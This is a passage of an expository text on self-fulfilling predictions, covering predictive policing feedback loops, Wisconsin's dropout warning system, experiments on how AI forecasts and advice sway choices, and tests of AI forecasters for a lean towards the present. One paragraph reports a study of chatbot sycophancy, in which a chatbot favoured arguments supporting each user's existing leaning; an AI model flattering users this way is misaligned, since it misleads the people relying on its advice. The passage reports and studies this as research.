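Predictive policing raises a different worry, that patrols produce the records used to justify more patrols. The best-known system, PredPol, was sold by a Californian company of the same name. It divided a city into small squares and predicted which ones would have the most crime on the next shift, so that commanders could send patrols there.

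In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug offences were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

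*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that the extra patrols make more arrests, which become training data for the next round of predictions. Lum and Isaac assumed, rather than observed, that patrols would raise recorded crime in the chosen squares by 20%, and found that the algorithm then predicted still more crime there. They therefore have stronger evidence that the records were skewed than that the skew grows.

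*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) shows why a gap in recorded crime between two areas might grow. In its model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, the police draw a ball and patrol the matching area. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. When the two areas have equal crime, an imbalance in the old records tends to persist, because the area with more balls gets more patrols and so more new balls. When one area has more crime, its share of the patrols keeps rising towards 100% instead of settling at its share of the crime.

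How fast this happens depends on how much crime differs between the areas. Suppose the urn starts with 50 balls for each area and one area has twice as much crime, so its proportionate share of patrols is two-thirds. By the time the police have recorded 5,500 crimes, that area will typically be getting about 91% of patrols. But if it has only 10% more crime, the records must grow more than a thousandfold before it gets even two-thirds of patrols. So a small difference in crime leads to a runaway loop in theory, but far too slowly to matter to a police force.

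One remedy in the model is to discount crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. If an area had an 80% chance of a patrol, the police would leave out 80% of the crimes they found there, and over time the records would reflect the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes reported by the public also weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it.

The main field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. They used a Los Angeles trial that randomly assigned patrols each day to follow either the algorithm's map or one drawn by police crime analysts. The racial and ethnic breakdown of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each police division stayed level or fell on the algorithm's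 days. Police made more arrests in the squares the algorithm chose, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

This is good evidence against the claim that switching from analysts to an algorithm quickly makes arrests more unequal, but much weaker evidence against the feedback argument. The analysts also worked from police records, so both maps could have sent patrols to the same neighbourhoods for the same bad reasons, and equal shares of arrests would then reflect equal bias. Because the two kinds of day alternated in the same places, any extra crimes recorded on the algorithm's days went into the records behind both maps. A feedback loop that took months to build up would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. The adjustment for higher crime is similarly weak because it relies on recorded crime, which is the measure in dispute.

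The trial also used forecasts of burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, whereas Lum and Isaac studied drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. PredPol said it did not use drug offences in its predictions, partly for this reason. Both studies can be right, because a forecast of burglaries probably reinforces itself much less than a forecast of drug arrests would.

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget, and Santa Cruz, where PredPol's maker was based, banned predictive policing the same year. The company changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Other firms still sell forecasts of where crime will happen, which the EU's AI Act restricts less than predictions about individuals.

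### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which made predictions about children in order to help them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15), based on more than 40 pieces of information about each. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) describes how the state built the system by testing many candidate models, keeping the best and averaging their predictions.

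The department said the scores could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But it did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically collect data on what schools did. A teacher with a list of high-risk pupils had to decide whether to call their parents, arrange tutoring or do nothing.

Juan Perdomo, whose proofs about calibrated forecasts appear earlier, led the main evaluation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). He and his colleagues used nearly a decade of data and found that the system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To test whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils whose scores fell just above or just below the cutoff between two risk labels. These pupils were nearly alike, so any difference in their graduation rates was probably due to the label. The warnings may have raised graduation by a single-digit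 percentage, but the data could not rule out that they had no effect.

The study does not show that the system failed, because it could have missed a gain of a few points, which would have been worth having in a state with tens of thousands of pupils in each year. But the comparison should have detected a large improvement in pupils' chances. Because schools did not record the help they gave, nobody knows whether they ignored the warnings or acted on them in ways that did not work.

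Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have targeted help just as efficiently without individual scores, by looking only at pupils' schools and districts, because dropping out depends so much on where a pupil goes to school. On this view, the system gave teachers accurate information about a problem they could do little to solve one pupil at a time. Money for the poorest districts might have done more, though they did not test that.

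Other early-warning systems have had better results. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues (2017) that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Unlike Wisconsin's schools, the schools in that experiment also got a set procedure for choosing help for pupils and checking whether it worked. The experiment measured results after one year, too early to show whether more pupils graduated. The contrast suggests that the procedure matters at least as much as the prediction, but the two programmes differed in many other ways.

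### Telling the three problems apart

Existing conditions could persist in all three services, but for different reasons. In Austria, the risk was that an agency would withhold help from people with low scores. In policing, the risk is that the data come to reflect where police patrol rather than where crime occurs. In Wisconsin, accurate predictions led to no effective action, so pupils' chances apparently changed little. Only withholding help makes a forecast fully self-fulfilling, because it changes what happens to people. Patrols may change only what gets recorded, although they certainly affect the people arrested, and the Wisconsin scores may hardly have affected the outcomes they predicted.

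The remedies differ as well. An agency that withholds help should offer it to more people with low scores, and a police force with distorted data should correct its records or collect better ones. Wisconsin's predictions were already good, so it needed instead to find something that worked for the pupils it had identified.

| Problem | What the agency's own records would show | What would test for it |
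|---|---|---|
| Withheld help | People with low scores do badly, as predicted | Offering the help to some of them at random |
| Distorted data | Recorded crime is high where patrols go | Patrolling some areas at random, or surveying victims |
| No effective action | Scores stay accurate year after year | Giving scores to some schools and not others, and recording the help |

When an agency scores everyone, its records cannot show what would have happened without the scores. If 20% of a low-scoring group find work, the score may have held them back or had no effect. It may even have helped, if only 15% would otherwise have found work. In all three cases, the agency's records would look like those of a system that predicts well.

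Wrong predictions are just as hard to interpret. The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that when the Wisconsin system predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The system could still rank pupils accurately by risk, since most pupils graduate, even in a high-risk group. But some of the predictions could have been wrong because a warning led a teacher to help and the pupil graduated. The records don't distinguish these pupils from those who were never in danger of missing graduation.

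Comparing results before and after a system's introduction doesn't isolate its effect, because the job market, the crime rate and school budgets change too. Comparing people just above and below a cut-off, as in Wisconsin, is better, but it measures only how a different label affects people near the cut-off. Pupils with the very worst scores may respond differently. This comparison also misses effects the system had on everyone, such as making teachers pay more attention to attendance or making advisers more pessimistic about all their clients.

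Even a comparison with people who had no scores would need care, because officials without scores make their own predictions, as the Los Angeles analysts did. Researchers have made few such comparisons. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, by Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), argues that their field has paid considerable attention to bias and discrimination but little to the ethical problems of predictions that shape their own outcomes.

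Zezulka and Genin recommend that agencies build some randomness into such systems so that researchers can evaluate them later. This need not be cruel when help is scarce, because some people will be turned away anyway. An employment office with 100 training places and 300 suitable people has to reject 200. If it drew lots among people with similar scores, including some with low scores, it would learn within a year or two whether the training worked for people the score would have ruled out.

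## Experiments on people who are told of a prediction

Experimenters can randomly choose who is told of a prediction, which few public agencies have done. Most of the experiments test whether a forecast can affect outcomes by changing people's expectations, without any official having to act on it. The most direct test with AI is Naito and Shirado's *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), which reports four online studies with 1,305 people in total.

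### A prediction already made

Naito and Shirado adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. She reads in the instructions that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She does not know the prediction, and her choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Taking both therefore always earns $1 more than taking Box B alone. But if she believes that the AI can foresee her choice, she may expect Box B to be full if she takes only that box.

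In Study 1, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when the instructions mentioned an AI, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. In Study 2, with 601 people, 45% gave it up after reading that an AI had made the prediction, 42% after a short chat with a chatbot that pretended to profile them, and 15.3% with a random generator. Across both studies, mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Neither study used an AI to make predictions or told participants how accurate the supposed AI was.

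Naito and Shirado report that telling people about an AI prediction reduced their earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. In the AI groups, 42.9% of people gave up $1, an average loss of about 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 available when Box B was full and 42.9% of the $1 available when it was empty. This comparison assumes that everyone would otherwise have taken both boxes. But 18% of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar, so mentioning an AI reduced earnings by about 25 cents per person.

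Belief in the AI's accuracy explains less of the choice to take one box than the paper's title suggests. In Study 2, people in the AI groups expected the AI, on average, to predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that rate, even someone who treats her choice as evidence of the prediction should expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. People who took one box also held much the same beliefs as people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they linked what they did to what they had expected to do, but they inferred this from a statistical model rather than measuring it in each person.

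The participants' comments suggest a simpler cause in some cases. Three of the six one-box participants whom Naito and Shirado quote had expected the AI to predict that they would take both boxes, so they tried to do the opposite. That earns nothing, because Box B is empty whenever the AI predicts that someone will take both. They seem to have misunderstood the game, although everyone had passed a comprehension check. A few quotations can't show how common this was, but people are more likely to try to outwit an AI than a wheel, so this misunderstanding may account for part of the gap.

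Study 3 asked 303 people about imagined situations. In one, an employer has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere, and you must decide whether to accept another interview. Across the three situations, 26.7% gave up the sure benefit when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. The influence of predictions is therefore not specific to AI. The 10.6% is a weak baseline because in two of the situations, people without a prediction had no reason to give anything up.

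*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) criticises Shafir and Tversky's 1992 Newcomb experiment because its 40 participants had no good reason to believe that the predictor's stated accuracy applied to them. Naito and Shirado did not state an accuracy, so their result measures what people assume about AI. A predictor with a real track record might have more or less influence.

### Whether the AI's predictions came true

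In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had earned. For half of them, the AI always predicted they would take only Box B, so the box held $3. For the others, it always predicted they would take both boxes, so Box B was empty. The predictions never changed, but the share that proved correct rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

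The rise came almost entirely from the group whose box was always empty. The regression results imply that the odds of taking both boxes rose by about 36% a round in that group and hardly changed in the other. By the last round, the AI was right about roughly 69% of the people with an empty box and 49% of those with a full one.

Ordinary learning explains this well. People who took only Box B when it was empty earned nothing and could earn $1 in the next round by taking both boxes. They might have learned that just as quickly if nobody had mentioned an AI. If people had been conforming to the prediction, those with a full box should have moved towards taking only Box B, and they did not. They had less reason to change, since they were earning $3 or $4 a round. Naito and Shirado did not use a random generator as a control because it could not convey a steady expectation about anyone's behaviour.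 A group that faced an empty box every round, with no predictor, would have been a better control.

Even in the last round, 30.6% of the people whose Box B was empty took only that box, twice the share in Study 2's random groups. Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI kept influencing people after its predictions failed. But nobody had told these people that the predictions were fixed, so some may have kept taking only Box B, hoping that the AI would learn and fill it.

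People's beliefs are better evidence for a loop. Their average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed near 58%, but the regression results imply that it rose from about 56% to 60% among people with an empty box and fell from 59% to 54% among the others. The prediction did not change, but it came to look slightly more accurate as people adjusted to their payoffs.

These experiments all involved individuals making choices worth about a dollar. Even in Study 4, each prediction stayed hidden until the participant had chosen, so its content could not influence the choice. Participants responded to the fact that a prediction existed, whereas a government's growth forecast influences people because they know the number.

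### Election forecasts and turnout

Voters see election forecasts before they choose. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote can be equivalent to an 87% chance that she will win, and Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether giving the chance of winning instead of the vote share keeps people from voting. They showed 4,151 Americans an imaginary Senate race. People who read the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who read the 87% figure expected her to get 64.6%, a landslide. About 93% of people said that they would vote, whichever forecast they saw, but people can say this and then not vote.

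Westwood and colleagues ran a game with 1,171 people in which a vote cost $1. Players won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, and they saw a randomly chosen forecast before each of five rounds. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect. Telling players that their group was larger or smaller also made no difference, so they were probably not calculating the chance of casting the decisive vote, and seem to have voted if they felt that it might matter.

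A fall in turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more. Suppose a candidate has 51% of the supporters and 60% of each side would vote. If a forecast of her victory lowers turnout by 3.4 points on both sides, she still gets 51% of the vote. If it lowers turnout only among her own supporters, she gets 49.5% and loses because of the forecast. Westwood and colleagues found no difference in this effect between the sides in the game. They suspect there was one in the 2016 presidential election, because the audience for forecasts of Hillary Clinton's victory leaned left, but they could not observe whether the readers stayed at home.

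*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) describes the dispute that followed. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the participants were underconfident. The results partly support him, since people shown an 87% chance put it at about 70% when asked. But the same people expected a landslide, and the experiment doesn't show which belief affects whether they vote. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found no significant effect on people's intention to vote, though Gelman thought their sample of 198 was too small to settle the question. He did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

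Evidence from real elections is mixed too. Turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when they voted after the release of exit polls, but exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than forecasts do. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that showed voters different polls during the 2010 races for US state governor. Westwood and colleagues report that experiments sending such messages by postcard did not affect turnout, though nobody can check whether people read the postcards. They report that a telephone experiment did affect turnout among the people it reached.

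### Forecasts that a whole group hears

One ballot has little effect on other voters, but each of Merton's depositors could lose money because of what the others did. The experiment in *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) was closer to the depositors' situation. In its laboratory economy, each participant ran a firm that produced more per worker when the other firms hired more. The economy could settle in a state where each firm hired about 6 workers and made a profit of about 3, or in one where each hired 16 and made 8. The researchers randomly announced either "Low employment is forecasted this period" or the opposite forecast.

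Groups often followed the announcements, even down to the low state, where they earned less than half as much. In these groups, the forecasts contained no information but came true because everyone had heard them. Other groups ignored the announcements and stayed in the high or the low state. The participants went through training rounds, which may have taught them to take the announcements seriously. Arifovic and colleagues cite a simpler game, by Beugnot and others, in which random announcements disrupted cooperation on the better outcome but never led groups to settle on the worse one.

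Official forecasts can also make people's expectations more alike. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, ran a laboratory economy in which participants' expectations influenced inflation. When the central bank published a single precise projection, participants disagreed less and were less uncertain.

People may also stop trusting a forecaster who is often wrong. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) includes this in a mathematical model, with no human participants, of a group that avoids a shared loss only if enough members contribute. In a group of ten that needs five contributors, a member who trusts the forecast contributes only if it shows exactly four others contributing, because her contribution then decides the outcome. If the forecaster predicts that three members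 will contribute, nobody does. The forecaster retrains on that result, predicts no contributors, and is right from then on. A prediction of five contributors would also have been right, and the group would have avoided the loss.

Góis and colleagues prove that retraining for accuracy is likely to end in the bad outcome when everyone trusts the forecast and belongs to one group. In some networks of overlapping groups, the only accurate forecast is that nobody will help. A forecaster who wants people in those networks to cooperate has to give an inaccurate forecast, and loses their trust. The model assumes that each member calculates perfectly, so it is unknown how far real people would behave like this.

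### Advice and the range of options

Advice can also affect which possibilities people consider. The simplest effect is anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls a person's estimate towards it. If an official expects 100 applications, an AI suggests 160, and she settles on 140, she has given the AI's number two-thirds of the weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting exercise about a municipal task, in which 69 participants who saw recommendations from two AI sources gave their own first judgment only about a third of the weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still influenced their estimates.

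Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult cases and advice from a model that ranked treatments by predicted risk of death. Each physician saw one kind of advice:

| Advice | Measure | Without the advice | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | Chose that treatment | 8.0% | 26.8% |
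| Two or three options to consider | Chose one of them | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Options to avoid, where the advice was poor | Chose one of those | 15.5% | 4.1% |

A list of options to avoid led physicians away from treatments that an expert panel had rated highly. A longer list of suggestions didn't keep their choices independent either. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, while always following the model would have given 31.8%. They often changed a poor recommendation into a similar but better plan. Unaided physicians chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different statistically from 56.3%.

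Chatbots may bring people's decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, and recorded each person's leaning beforehand. The chatbot favoured arguments that supported the person's leaning, but talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the reverse. Accuracy improved on tasks with a right answer, so some of the convergence was learning. Accuracy can't be checked on questions of taste or politics, where convergence could mean that fewer views survive.

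Two other studies give more reason to worry about lost options. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how close each product idea was in meaning to the average of the others, so a higher score means less variety. In one comparison, people's ideas scored 0.61 and AI-generated ones scored between 0.74 and 0.82. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice became less willing to leave a question open, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy restored some of that willingness, but not all.

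Advice does not always change decisions, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. An adviser could tell them little they did not already know about their own values and money, while the sepsis model had information about risk that the physicians lacked.

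### Professionals at work

Field experiments with professionals have generally found smaller effects than laboratory experiments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted each applicant's chance of admission. Two equally good models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

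The result is less reassuring than it looks because the university admitted so few people. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, so the higher score could have raised their chances by a quarter. The scores also differed by only about one and a half steps on average. The experiment does rule out that officers simply followed the score.

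The pattern is similar in courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analysed a trial in which a judge received risk scores for some arrested people but not others. Lee and colleagues summarise the overall effect as small. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges who received such scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time. That rate is weak evidence of influence, since a judge may agree with a score without having been swayed by it. In Virginia, however, higher risk scores led to longer sentences, though judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the scores less over time.

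These professionals could ignore the forecast with little consequence. Unlike participants in an online game, they also had files, training and colleagues. The setting matters even in the laboratory. Arifovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Fisher in which groups followed random announcements in every session under one set of trading rules, and in fewer than half of sessions under another.

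The experiments show that a prediction can change what people do even if no official acts on it, most clearly when each person's best choice depends on what others expect. They don't show how a forecast becomes a budget or a planning rule. An experiment on individual belief would not have detected what happened at Hamsterley Colliery, where the policy no longer depended on anyone believing the forecast.

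## Tests of AI forecasters for a lean towards the present

To preserve the status quo, predictions would have to favour it as well as change what people do. A forecaster leans towards the present if change happens more often than it forecasts. It can expect most things to stay the same without leaning, because most things do. For example, an AI system that gives each of 100 governments a 95% chance of lasting the year has no lean if about five fall, but it has one if fifteen do.

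### How accurate AI forecasters have become

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least over a few months. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores from ForecastBench, a test with questions about economic data and world events. The best AI systems score 68.8, compared with 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Ordinary people average 62.8, and chatbots without special tuning score a little over 61.

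A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100 on this index, and one who gave every question a 50% probability would score 50. These values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √E), where E is the average squared error. Under that formula, a score of 68.9 corresponds to an average squared error of about 0.097.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer new ones, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the 2024 group worked largely alone, although teams do better. It adds that when OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices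 along with the questions, its forecasts correlated 0.994 with those prices. An AI system that copies a market will share whatever lean the market has.

The forecasting website Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The 95% interval for the spring result runs from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the AI team. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer.

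### How a good score can hide a lean

Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether something will change within a few months, and 100 end in change. The table shows scores for four invented forecasters, using the formula above without the adjustment for difficulty.

| Forecasts of change | Average squared error | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.0900 | 70.0 |
| 5% every time | 0.0925 | 69.6 |
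| 90% on 100 questions, of which 40 end in change, and 5% on the rest | 0.1053 | 67.6 |
| 40% on the same 100 questions, and 6.7% on the rest | 0.0800 | 71.7 |

The forecaster who always answers 10% is calibrated and scores well, but never identifies a turning point. The third forecaster finds 40 of the 100 changes and still scores worse, because she is too sure of the cases she picks, though a minister would learn far more from her. If she had given those cases the correct probability, 40%, she would have had the best score of all. So the scoring does reward people who spot turning points, but only slightly, since she would have beaten someone who spots none by just 1.7 points.

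A lean towards the present lowers the score even less. The forecaster who always answers 5% halves the chance of every change but loses only 0.4 points. A government that prepared only for events with at least an 8% chance would prepare for every change if it used the 10% forecasts, and for none if it used the 5% forecasts. Two forecasters with almost the same score could therefore lead to opposite decisions. To find a lean, researchers have to check how often the events that a forecaster called unlikely happened.

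There is reason to expect AI forecasters to lean towards the present, because they are built on AI systems that learn from text about the past and they rely heavily on historical frequencies. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers the use of these frequencies their main advantage over people, who lack the time to look up a base rate for every part of a forecast. The method works well as long as the future resembles the past, which it mostly does over a few months.

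Tests of AI forecasters rarely cover events far in the future. Metaculus scored its spring 2026 tournament on 297 questions about events due between January and May. An institution with a 1% chance of collapse each month has a 95% chance of surviving five months, but only a 30% chance of surviving ten years. A forecaster that treated its collapse as impossible would barely lower its tournament score, but would badly mislead anyone planning a decade ahead.

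### What the tests have found

Older models overestimated the chance of change. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 past Metaculus questions, requesting only a probability. On average, their probabilities of a yes were between 7 and 14 percentage points too high. A yes on Metaculus usually means that something has happened. But these models were poor forecasters. Once Spiro removed the questions whose answers they had probably seen in training, their squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Today's systems look up evidence and are much more accurate, so they may not share the bias.

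Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, may have found the same bias in newer models, though they call it optimism. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about topics such as exams, business and health, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the score is their sum minus 100. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, which the paper counts as optimistic. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7, which it counts as pessimistic.

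However, optimism and pessimism can produce the same score. A model scores +10 if it puts success at 60% and failure at 50%, or success at 50% and failure at 60%. A positive score shows only that the model's two answers are too high when taken together. Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average answer of each kind with 50%, but the scenarios have no correct answers, so an average above 50% isn't necessarily a mistake.

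Both results would make sense if models tend to overrate whatever the question mentions. The direction of the lean would then depend on the wording. An official who asked whether a hospital would close would get too high a chance of closure, and asking whether it would stay open would give too low a one. Asking both ways would reveal the problem, and giving the model a base rate may remove it, since the scores fell to zero when a scenario stated one. A warning helped less, as GPT-5.4's average answer fell by only 3.6 points, about a third of its score of +10, when Cho and Koshiyama told it to correct for optimism.

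The direction of the bias also depends on how a company trains its model. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw models with the chatbots that companies made from them by further training. This training raised the scores of all four of Meta's Llama models and lowered those of all five of Alibaba's Qwen models, so language models are not inherently biased in one direction.

Experiments on whether models prefer existing arrangements have produced conflicting results. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, summarizes two earlier experiments, in which the models tested by Malberg and colleagues preferred change on average and those tested by Horton and colleagues preferred the status quo. Prompts in such experiments often combine several cues, such as calling an option the status quo and hinting that somebody recommends it.

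Jhang tested whether a status quo label alone affects a model's judgement, using 32 invented everyday decisions. In one version, the prompt described an option as the status quo but explained that chance had decided this and that switching cost nothing. The model then gave the probability that the option was better for the person concerned. Jhang found no confirmed effect of the label, whereas advice from an informed adviser shifted the answers by more than five points in every model setting. The test could therefore detect a strong influence, though Jhang warns that the result does not prove that no effect exists. The result is also narrow because the model knew the label was random. Real institutions often exist for a reason, and a model could overrate that reason. The test also asked which option was better, which is different from forecasting whether a change will happen.

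A clearer lean appears when models extend a series of numbers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models a chart of 40 values and asked what would come next. Each value equalled a fraction ρ of the one before, plus a random shock. The latest value doesn't help predict the next one if ρ is 0, and is the best forecast of it if ρ is 1. Bini and colleagues worked out from each model's forecasts the ρ it seemed to be using.

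Smaller models used too high a ρ, the share of a value's gap from the average expected to remain after each step, so their forecasts stayed too close to the latest value. Larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were about right one step ahead but made the same error five steps ahead. Suppose the latest value is 20 above average and ρ is 0.4. The right forecast for five steps ahead is 0.2 above average, because 0.4 to the fifth power is about 0.01. A forecaster who used 0.8 would predict 6.6 above average.

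An official forecaster who made this mistake would treat a temporary slump as lasting, which is what Fatás accuses European officials of doing after 2008. In a boom, the same mistake would make forecasts too hopeful. People also made this mistake in the original experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, so replacing human forecasters with these models would not necessarily have made matters worse. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Telling the large models the exact formula behind the series made their one-step forecasts worse, although it had made no difference to people, and this result is still worth testing on current models.

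### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself give the most worrying evidence of a lean towards the present, and human forecasters show the same lean. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists this proof and a separate proof of a more general result, which people found without AI and announced on the same day.

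One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Some forecasters may have thought that a proof by a mathematician and an AI together would not count. But Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is stronger evidence because the errors are all in the same direction. Still, lists of failed forecasts tend to omit the successful ones, and Alexander notes that some experts do not think there is a problem.

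In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland puts the chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem at 2% by 2027 and 40% by 2030. The 2% reflects the prize rules more than the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so almost nothing could have qualified in time. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel each gave about 20% for 2030, which may reflect the same rule.

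Mayland also calculated a base rate from the historical record. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, which had been open for about a century on average, so the chance of a solution was about 1% a year. The 5% forecast for 2026 was well above this, so the forecasters had allowed for AI, but probably not enough. If base rates are most misleading in fast-changing fields, AI advisers will be least reliable on subjects where governments most need to prepare for change.

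### Errors that models share

If several AI forecasters lean the same way, a government that consults all of them will get no warning of the lean. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on the 568 questions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasters reduces the variance of their error by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only about 15% if the errors correlate at 0.77.

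Part of this correlation would appear even without shared bias, because when an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. The human range also comes from a different study, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Comparing the models with individual people on the same questions would have been a fairer test.

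Newer systems also agree closely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post by Scott Alexander, describes asking two commercial AI forecasters, FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, so the two systems may have agreed because the answer was reasonable. Using more systems doesn't help either. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the professionals beat a team of all 274 AI systems by 12.08 points a question, but barely beat the ten best.

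Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the answers that the three models later gave, but it had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

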